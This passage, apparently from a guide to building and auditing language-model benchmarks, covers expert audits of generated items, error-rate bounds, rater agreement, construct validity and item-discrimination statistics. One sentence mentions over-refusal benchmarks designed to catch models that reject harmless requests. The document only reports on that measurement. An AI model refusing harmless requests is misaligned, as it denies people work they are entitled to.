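Developers can also ask others not to train for the benchmark. *DiscoGen* (2026) presents a public generator of machine-learning research tasks and DiscoBench, a fixed set of similar tasks, and asks that nobody deliberately optimize for DiscoBench. *DiscoGen* tested its own agents before publication, when nobody outside the project could have practised on the tasks. It also found that prompts tuned on a wider range of generated tasks worked better in entirely new domains, so training on a varied generator can teach general skills.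 For results published after the release, readers need to know whether the model's developers used the generator in training.

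## Expert checks on a sample of generated items

Someone has to read each sampled item as a solver would, with only the text, to check that it means what the code computes. Rebuilding the benchmark from its code or rerunning its answer program cannot reveal ambiguous wording.

Suppose the network benchmark's generator can pick the same person twice, so it sometimes produces the question "Can a message travel from A to A?" In the earlier graph, messages go from A to C to D to B to E. One reader answers "yes" because A already has the message, while another answers "no" because no route leads back to A. The stored answer depends on whether the programmer counted the starting person as reached. If the generator picks both people at random from networks of 20, one question in 20 will be like this, and a careful reader could reject the stored answer to any of them.

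Experts can find this problem without labeling every item. In an expert audit, people with relevant knowledge read a sample of the finished items and judge the questions, the answers or both.

### Errors that running the code did not reveal

For VeRA, the source of the earlier apple template, Cheng and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, instead of human writers. For each existing mathematics problem, GPT-5 wrote a question template, a generator of suitable values and an answer program. The code had to run on sampled values and reproduce the original problem's known answer. A language model then checked the new questions for contradictions and ambiguity. When a check failed, GPT-5 received the error and tried again, up to 20 times.

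VeRA also makes harder problems by changing the calculation, for instance by replacing a right angle with an angle that varies. These problems have no known answer to match, so GPT-5 also acts as a judge. It receives the new question five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one, and labels each answer right or wrong. The problem passes if at least four of the five labels are correct.

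Six auditors with PhD-level training in science or mathematics then solved the finished problems without seeing the code. A senior auditor reviewed any answer that differed from the program's. The auditors accepted all 209 new problems that kept the original calculation. Of the 2,299 harder ones, they accepted only 1,733 (75.4%) at first, although all of these had passed the automatic checks. They found three kinds of error that execution could not catch:

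- The answer program mishandled a boundary between whole numbers or fractions. For example, a program could count the positive whole numbers below 3.5 by rounding down to 3. For the numbers below 4, the same method gives 4, but only 1, 2 and 3 qualify.
- The template allowed two readings, while the program computed the answer to one of them.
- The sampled values made the task trivial. In the network benchmark, a limit of ten steps would never matter in a network of five people.

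VeRA repaired the faulty code, wording or range of values. Another 454 problems then passed, which made 95.1% of the harder problems usable.

For some sources, a model also picked the hardest of up to five candidates for each original problem. The auditors initially accepted these selected candidates less often than the unselected ones (54.0% versus 63.5% for problems based on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad questions). A faulty question can look difficult, so selecting for difficulty may also select for faults. Developers who keep only items that are hard for models therefore have more reason to audit them.

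### What auditors see and what they judge

Auditors who can see the stored answer may accept it too readily, like the annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* who accepted four of 14 wrong labels. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) avoided this in an audit of FuzzyBench, whose items describe a function in words and supply an input. For each of 100 random items, an annotator read the description without seeing the stored answer. The annotators found 98 descriptions unambiguous and wrote an output for each, and 92 of these outputs matched the stored answer exactly. One description they found ambiguous asked for a function to split a line of data into fields but did not specify the output format.

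A different annotator read a generated "pseudo-program" for each item instead of the description. None of the pseudo-programs seemed ambiguous, yet only 88 outputs matched the key. Readers can evidently find an item clear and still disagree with its answer, so auditors should solve items as well as rate their clarity.

A mismatch between a reader's answer and the key doesn't show which is wrong. *RECON* (2026) asks questions about long investigation files, with answers that code derives from the facts of each case. Three annotators, given the relevant extracts, answered each of 60 questions to measure human performance. Their majority answer matched the key on only 38. An auditor who treated every mismatch as an error in the key would reject more than a third of these questions. On difficult items, someone has to compare the reader's reasoning with the program's derivation before deciding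 which is wrong.

In other audits, the reviewers see everything. *SciCodePile* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 scientific programming tasks with tests written by a language model. Two reviewers read 40 randomly chosen tasks and checked whether the tests covered the written requirements and accepted the reference solution. They found 34 tasks fully sound and six with minor faults, such as a missing edge case or a test that was too lenient. All 40 ran, although a few needed small repairs, such as adding a missing import.

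This approach is good for finding gaps in tests, but reviewers who know the reference solution may not notice that the instructions omit something a solver needs. The best of 15 models solved 12.3% of the tasks on one attempt, and details missing from the instructions could explain some of the failures.

An audit also covers only the questions the auditors were asked. In *MisleadQA* (2026), two auditors checked 150 items, and both passed 149 of them. However, they were told to assume that the source facts were correct, so the result is evidence about how the texts were put together, not about whether the answers are true.

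In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) used reviewers mainly to judge realism. Three language models wrote 2,052 code-completion tasks. Automatic checks removed 89 that failed to run, and a similarity filter removed 41 that were too close to public benchmarks. Two blinded reviewers then read each of the remaining 1,922 tasks and rejected 122 (6.3%). The most common reasons were that a task was unrealistically tidy (32% of rejections), was too simple (28%), neglected edge cases (23%) or was in the wrong category (17%). These faults affect what a task measures, but a task that has them can still run.

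### Readers who know the language

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined 12 benchmarks that developers use to test language models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled a sample of items from each benchmark as valid, flawed or severely flawed. The samples were 250 items from the larger benchmarks and a tenth of the items from the smaller ones.

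Benchmarks that people had written, translated or corrected generally did much better than unchecked machine output. The sample from WinoGrande-IS, which people had translated and adapted, contained no severely flawed items. In two machine translations of ARC, an American school science test, 55% and 20% of the sampled items were valid. One question in the weaker translation consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. The other translation changed Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson, which removed a clue to the answer.

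In another benchmark, ScaLA, a program produced the labels. It treats sentences from existing texts as grammatical and makes ungrammatical ones by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words. The developers had checked a sample of the altered sentences, but only in Danish. The Icelandic reviewers found altered sentences that were still grammatical. In one, a politician discusses the share of small fishing boats "in this bill", and the sentence works equally well without the word for "bill". Code that produces sound labels in one language can therefore produce wrong ones in another.

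The reviewers knew which benchmarks were machine-made, and Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the reviewers' judgments. The researchers also did not measure whether the faults changed the ranking of models. But any Icelandic speaker could confirm many of the examples. In one reading test, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text used the word for the bird, even though the test's creators said they had used no machine translation.

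### How much a clean sample proves

If a share *p* of all items is faulty, the probability that *n* random items include no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/*n* for all but the smallest samples.

| Items read, with no faults found | 95% upper bound on the share of faulty items |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
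| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The reviewers of SciCodePile found no serious faults in 40 tasks, so under the formula the rate of serious faults could be up to 7.2%. The formula assumes a benchmark much larger than the sample. With only 200 tasks in total, an exact calculation lowers the limit to 12 tasks, or 6%.

The bound also assumes that auditors notice every fault in the items they check. If they notice only 70% of faults, the bound for 150 items rises from 2.0% to about 2.8%. Control items, like those in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, can be used to estimate this detection rate.

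When auditors do find errors, the sample gives a range for the error rate of the full set. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated about 200,000 programming tasks to train models. These tasks have the same parts as a benchmark. Language models wrote several solutions to each task, and the most common output on each test became its expected answer. The solution that did best on these tests became the reference.

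People then checked 150 randomly chosen tasks. They judged 90.0% to be well defined, but 19 (12.7%) had a wrong reference solution. The 95% interval for this error rate is roughly 8% to 19%, so between 16,000 and 38,000 of the reference solutions could be wrong. Halving the width of the interval would require about four times as many checks.

These calculations need a random sample. The audit in *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 380 expert-written bioengineering questions, deliberately covered only the extremes: 20 questions that at most three of 21 models answered correctly, and 20 that every model answered correctly. The experts removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision. Checking the extremes was an efficient way to find faults, but the high fault rate among these 40 questions is weak evidence about the rate among the other 340.

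Cheng and colleagues' experts did not audit VeRA's versions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, but the team used a similar clue to assess them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered all 1,319 original questions and one new version of each. Both models missed 28 of the originals (2.1%) but only 10 of the new versions (0.8%). If strong models mostly miss such easy questions because of faulty wording or answer keys, rewriting removed some of the faults. But GPT-5 also wrote the new versions, so it may have interpreted an ambiguous question the same way when writing it and when answering it. An expert could read the 10 missed versions in an afternoon.

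Automated reviewers can read every item and so avoid sampling error. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) used one to check 1,682 software-engineering questions from APTBench and classified 43.2% as lacking a single correct answer that matched the key. Such a figure still includes the reviewer's mistakes, but people can estimate how often it is wrong by checking a random sample of its verdicts.

### Sampling by template

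Errors in generated items often share a cause. In the *X-Coder* audit, 12.7% of tasks also had wrong expected outputs in their tests, and a single fault accounted for 94% of the wrong outputs. The tasks with this fault asked for a function without saying how the program should read input or print its result. Code that only defines a function prints nothing when it runs, so the candidate solutions could all produce the same empty output. Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects such tests automatically.

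*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found three errors in a random sample of machine-learning questions. All three involved a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor in the use of a theorem. No simple filter would catch errors of this kind, but reviewers would know which calculations to recheck.

When a template causes the errors, reading many items from the same template wastes effort. According to *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the 14 faulty templates in StepGame affected 7.6% of the one-step items and 54.3% of the ten-step items in its main test set. If all 214 templates were equally common, an auditor who read 150 random one-step items would see only about half of the templates and would probably miss about seven of the faulty ones. Reading one sentence from each template would cover all 214.

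Shared templates also weaken the bounds in the table. Suppose auditors find no errors in 150 items, but these come from only 20 of a benchmark's thousand templates. If a faulty template spoils every item it produces, the auditors have effectively made 20 checks, and the upper bound is 13.9% instead of 2.0%. For the 209 problems that passed without an error, Cheng and colleagues report a bound of 1.4% if each problem counts separately and 2.0% if each of the 149 original problems behind them counts once.

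Reading one item per template is not always enough, because some faults appear only for certain values, as VeRA's boundary errors did. Auditors should also read items with the smallest, largest and borderline values. Such a sample helps find faults, but to estimate the share of faulty items, developers have to account for how often the generator uses each template and range of values.

### When auditors disagree

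Auditors' verdicts are labels, so developers can calculate agreement between them. But most items in a good benchmark pass, and coefficients such as kappa can be very low when one label dominates. Zheng and colleagues had two raters check generated exam questions for fatal flaws. The raters agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions that both completed, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32. The published totals imply that both raters rejected one question and that only one rater rejected each of four others. The audit is good evidence that few questions are fatally flawed, but it does not reliably identify the flawed ones.

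The *MisleadQA* audit is more extreme. One auditor passed all 150 items and the other passed 149, so they agreed on 99.3% of items. Cohen's kappa is nevertheless 0, because one auditor gave every item the same verdict.

The same arithmetic can expose doubtful figures. Sun and colleagues report that their reviewers agreed on 38 of 40 tasks, with a kappa of about 0.92. If each reviewer called about 85% of the tasks fully sound, chance agreement would be 0.745 and kappa about 0.80. Kumarappan and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82, which are consistent only if about half of the verdicts were rejections. If each reviewer had rejected 6.3% of the tasks, kappa would have been about 0.24. The counts of rejected and faulty tasks don't depend on these coefficients and are more useful for deciding whether to trust the benchmark.

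The main conclusion can also hold when agreement is low. Ingimundarson and colleagues report an alpha of 0.22 for a machine translation of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Their three reviewers disagreed about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, but none called any of the 250 items valid.

The reverse can happen in the network benchmark. Suppose two auditors give the same answer to every question except those of the form "Can a message travel from A to A?", which make up 5% of the items. If half of each auditor's answers are "yes", they agree on 95% of the items and kappa is 0.9, well above the usual cut-off. The developers would have to read the disagreements to notice that they all involve the same kind of question. They could then make the generator choose two different people, or state in the instructions whether a person can send a message to themselves.

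## Whether the scores reflect the intended ability

Suppose the network benchmark has a perfect answer key and a perfect grader, but 90% of its answers are "yes", so a constant "yes" scores 90%. Two models that both score 91% may then differ greatly in how well they trace routes:

| | Correct on "yes" items (90% of the benchmark) | Correct on "no" items (10%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "yes" | 100% | 0% | 90% |
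| Model 1 | 100% | 10% | 91% |
| Model 2 | 92% | 82% | 91% |

The benchmark has low construct validity, meaning that its overall score is poor evidence of the ability to trace routes. An expert who audited every item would still find nothing wrong, because each question is clear and each answer is correct.

### The parts of construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for it, four of which matter most here:

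- Coverage, or content validity: the items represent all the important aspects of the ability. A network benchmark with no route longer than two links leaves out most of the difficulty.
- Convergent validity: scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, such as other graph benchmarks.
- Discriminant validity: scores correlate less with tests of other abilities. If the network scores follow scores on a history quiz just as closely, they may reflect the general quality of the models.
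- Predictive validity: scores predict performance in real use, such as working out which computers an intruder could reach from an infected one.

Developers of a generator have the most control over coverage. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, express it as a number. Experts first list the groups of items that the benchmark should contain. If there are *G* groups, *n* is the number of items in a group and *k* is the number wanted in each, then:

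coverage = 1 − (sum of the penalties *p*(*n*) for all groups) / *G*

The penalty is largest for an empty group and shrinks as the group approaches *k* items. Suppose the network benchmark should have at least 20 items for each route length from one to five links, but the actual counts are 60, 40, 20, 5 and 0. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 for an empty group to 0 at 20 items, the five penalties are 0, 0, 0, 0.75 and 1, so coverage is 1 − 1.75/5 = 0.65.

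The framework uses a language model to assign each generated text to groups, whereas a graph generator can count the links exactly. In either case, the formula can't detect a group that the experts forgot to list.

### What developers report

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined the 445 benchmarks. Developers had enlarged 47.5% of them with synthetic examples. While 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, this figure is generous because it includes arguments, such as a claim that the design better captures users' intentions, as well as tests. Specifically, 35.2% came with a comparison to similar benchmarks, 32.4% with a human baseline and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

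Many developers also left it unclear what they wanted to measure. About a fifth of the papers did not define the ability or other phenomenon being tested, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions provided to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Even good exam questions can be unrepresentative. A mathematics exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that are easy to work with, so the scores wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones.

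The reviewers often disagreed. Two of them read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their mean agreement was .524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa (the S coefficient in the earlier table). This is well below the usual cut-offs, so the percentages are approximate. The mean covers 30 questions, so it doesn't show how reliable any single percentage is. Deciding whether a paper contains evidence of validity probably takes more judgement than deciding whether it contains a statistical test.

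### Comparing benchmarks with one another

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested convergence and discrimination directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

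Benchmarks of the same capability mostly ranked the models similarly. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another, so the scores are poor evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in these models. The agreement may arise because some models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove this general factor but suggest doing so in future work.

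The accuracy score on BBQ, a well-known bias test, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. A typical question states that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ's accuracy score had a 0.15 higher correlation with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise this score by improving a model's reasoning without making the model less biased.

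The scoring format also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, free responses scored by exact match, and free responses scored by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A high correlation between the network benchmark and another yes-or-no graph test could therefore come partly from the shared format. A graph test that asks for the whole route would be a better comparison.

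Low correlations are harder to interpret. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, which may mean that some are invalid or that "safety" covers several separate things. Developers designed over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that reject harmless requests, and, as they intended, models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on them.

Repeating the comparison for a new benchmark takes little work, because Desai and colleagues released all their scores. A developer can run the new items on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks rank those models most similarly.

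### When a language model writes the items

Generated items can follow their guidelines well and still be a poor substitute for human-written ones. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests, using Wikipedia passages from the original datasets. CondaQA's questions are about the implications of negated statements, and DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic.

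The instructions for the original human writers worked poorly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones over several rounds. In the final version, the model wrote eight questions for each passage and then filtered them in further calls. One researcher then judged samples and found 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. Sixteen NLP researchers also compared human and generated items without being told which was which. They generally preferred the model's passage edits, which followed the guidelines more closely.

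All seven models tested scored higher on the generated DROP items than on the human-written ones. Most also scored higher on the generated CondaQA items, but Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the human-written ones. The models also ranked differently on the two versions of CondaQA, so a developer could choose a different model depending on which version they used.

Some of the difference in difficulty may come from how Gill and colleagues selected the items. They kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid, and only questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. Both filters probably removed some hard items. They also suspect that their step-by-step prompts made the questions simpler. The study used two datasets and one model to write the items, which is too little to show that generated items are always easier. But it shows that experts can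 approve items without noticing a change in difficulty, so developers have to run models on both versions to detect one.

### Scores from part of the input

Developers can look for shortcuts by hiding the part of the input that a model should need, which is called a partial-input baseline. For the network benchmark, they could provide the question without the links. If half of the answers are "yes", a model should then score about 50%, and a much higher score would mean that something in the question reveals the answer. A constant answer, like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, is the extreme case because it uses none of the input.

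Balancing the answers does not remove every clue. Suppose half the networks have 10 links and half have 30, and the answer is "yes" for 20% of the sparse networks and 80% of the dense ones. Half the answers are "yes" overall, but a program that counts sentences and answers "yes" only for the long texts scores 80% without tracing any route. The developers can remove this clue by generating equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items at each number of links.

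*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a similar clue in MMLU. Many models tend to choose "All of the above" whenever it is an option. That was usually the right answer in most of the subjects examined, so models did unusually well on some of the harder questions.

A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees the whole item may not use it. Contrast sets test this more directly by including slightly different versions of an item that have different answers. In the network benchmark, reversing one link on the only route from A to B changes the answer from "yes" to "no" but leaves the number of sentences the same. A program that bases its answer on the number of sentences would get one of the two versions wrong.

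CondaQA groups four versions of each passage. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the fire destroys the guitar too, so he can no longer play it. Gill and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini was right on 72.4% of the original human-written items but answered all four versions correctly for only 45.9% of the questions. People scored 91.9% and 81.6% on the same two measures.

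Some of this drop would occur without any shortcut, because a model that must get all four answers right has four chances to make a mistake. If o3-mini were 72.4% accurate on every version and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right 0.724⁴ = 27% of the time. The lower figure therefore shows that the model is unreliable on this kind of question, but not that it relies on a shortcut.

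### Items that weak models pass and strong models fail

The results of many models can also point to individual items that need checking. Item discrimination is how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between success on one item and the overall score:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the mean score of the models that got the item right, M₀ is the mean score of those that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of models that got the item right. Researchers often leave the item out of the overall score so that it doesn't correlate with itself.

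Suppose six models score 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the rest of the network benchmark. On one item, the three weakest are right and the three strongest are wrong. Then M₁ is 50, M₀ is 80, s is 17.1 and p is 0.5, so:

r = ((50 − 80) / 17.1) × 0.5 = −0.88

A wrong answer key could produce this result. If a route exists but the key is "no", the strong models are marked wrong for finding it and the weak models are marked right for missing it. Correcting the key would reverse every model's grade and change r to +0.88.

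*Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the pass rate of the top 27% of models minus that of the bottom 27%. If 9 of the 27 strongest models and 18 of the 27 weakest pass an item, the result is 9/27 − 18/27, or about −0.33.

In tests for people, *Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) aims for a discrimination of at least 0.2 and notes that very easy and very hard items tend to have lower values. Discrimination also depends on the question format. In *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history, mean discrimination was 0.608 for one kind of multiple-choice question but only 0.245 for true-or-false questions. Weak models can guess half of the true-or-false answers correctly, which probably makes them harder to tell apart from strong models. The same would apply to the network benchmark's yes-or-no questions, so a low positive value there is little cause for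 concern.

These calculations require the result of every model on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes researchers for routinely discarding these results once they have the total score. It presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items.

Truong and colleagues tested whether such statistics find real faults. They used a related measure, the average correlation between an item and all the others, to pick the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks, which experts then reviewed. In the benchmark with the highest rate, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%). But some benchmarks have so many faults that even an unselected sample would contain many. A separate check of the first 100 questions in GSM8K found about 30 faulty, mostly because of the grader.

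One flagged GSM8K question asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices with two decimal places. Such faults can change rankings substantially. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after the benchmark was revised.

### Why an odd pattern is not proof of an error

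A negative correlation can have several causes, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell them apart. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four possible faults: a wrong key, faulty grading, an ambiguous question, or an item that tests the wrong skill. Its method puts the most suspicious items first for human reviewers and doesn't try to determine which fault is present. One example of unclear wording comes from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, where a prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that wrote about an actual bird scored better.

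The item may also have no fault, since odd patterns arise by chance when there are few models. If exactly three of six models pass an item unrelated to their overall ability, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they are the three weakest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models, and drawing them from at least ten organizations because models from the same developer tend to share mistakes.

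A valid item can also test a different ability from the rest of the benchmark. If most network items reward fast, approximate reading and a few reward careful attention to direction, different models may do well on each kind. Truong and colleagues' method assumes that one ability explains all the scores, and they show that valid items can correlate negatively when that assumption is false.

The choice of models can change which items look suspicious. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) analyses six models at a time, using 20 responses from each model to each item, and treats its results as conditional on the models chosen. It flags unusual items for review instead of removing them automatically.

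Conversely, a normal pattern doesn't prove that an item is right. If strong models tend to share the key's mistake, an item with a wrong key will have a positive correlation. The method also depends on most of the other items being sound. This is a particular weakness for generated benchmarks, where one bug can affect thousands of items. Suppose a bug reverses 60% of the network benchmark's answers. A perfect model scores 40%, while a model that is always wrong scores 60%. The items with correct keys then have negative correlations, and the faulty ones have positive correlations.

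### Items that every model misses

The point-biserial correlation is undefined for an item that every model misses, because M₁, the mean score of the models that got the item right, does not exist. The item may be very hard, or it may have a wrong answer key, missing information or a grader that rejects the right answer.

The number of possible answers affects how likely it is that every model fails an item by chance. If 20 models guessed independently on a yes-or-no question, the probability that all would be wrong is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With ten options, it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If all 20 models fail a yes-or-no item, the failures therefore almost certainly have a common cause, though it could be a mistake that the models share.

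Responses marked wrong can help reviewers decide what to check. If nearly all the models give the same wrong answer, reviewers can check the answer key first. If the models' answers are scattered, the question may be hard or may lack information. For a generated benchmark, sorting the missed items by template also helps, since a fault in one template should produce a cluster of misses.

Removing every such item without checking would be a mistake, because a benchmark needs some items that current models can't solve. This measure is also undefined for items that every model passes. Those items don't help rank the models, but their answers may be correct, and the benchmark may still need them for coverage.

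### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

Instead of examining benchmarks in pairs or items one by one, researchers can model many scores at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the standard model that psychologists use for tests of people:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, called factors. The table L gives each benchmark's loadings, which show how strongly its scores depend on each factor. The errors e are specific to each benchmark. If two graph tests had high loadings on the same factor and a history quiz had a low loading on it, that would be evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

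Larger language models do better on almost everything, so the main factor may simply represent size. Kearns therefore makes each ability depend on the logarithm of the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), plus a remainder that size doesn't explain. Kearns also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of guessing, rises as ability increases and flattens near 100%.

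Kearns fitted this model to the results of 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. With the standard method, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tasks. With the new method, three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and an intuitive grasp of meaning, and the third as keeping track of several steps.

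The results in Kearns's thesis suggest that the S-shaped curve revealed that the dominant factor was illusory, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size. A version with the curve but without size found almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Adding size improved the statistics that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened the direct measures of fit.

In a second experiment, Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of results on the hidden task to predict the strongest 20%. The new method's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One task, about working out when someone was free, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the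 two methods' averages.

The method also depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. It needs parameter counts, which companies often keep secret for their leading models. It treats all the questions within a task as equally difficult and the models as a representative sample, although many models on the public leaderboard were closely related. An earlier study of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept every model with complete results.

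Kearns named the factors after seeing which tasks went together, so the names are interpretations that a new study would have to test. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, so a factor could partly reflect skill with that format. This would be a serious concern because format strongly affected the rankings in Desai and colleagues' comparison. Researchers could check by adding free-response tasks that test the same abilities. Even then, the factors would only summarize benchmark scores, and showing that they predict performance in real work would require data from that work.
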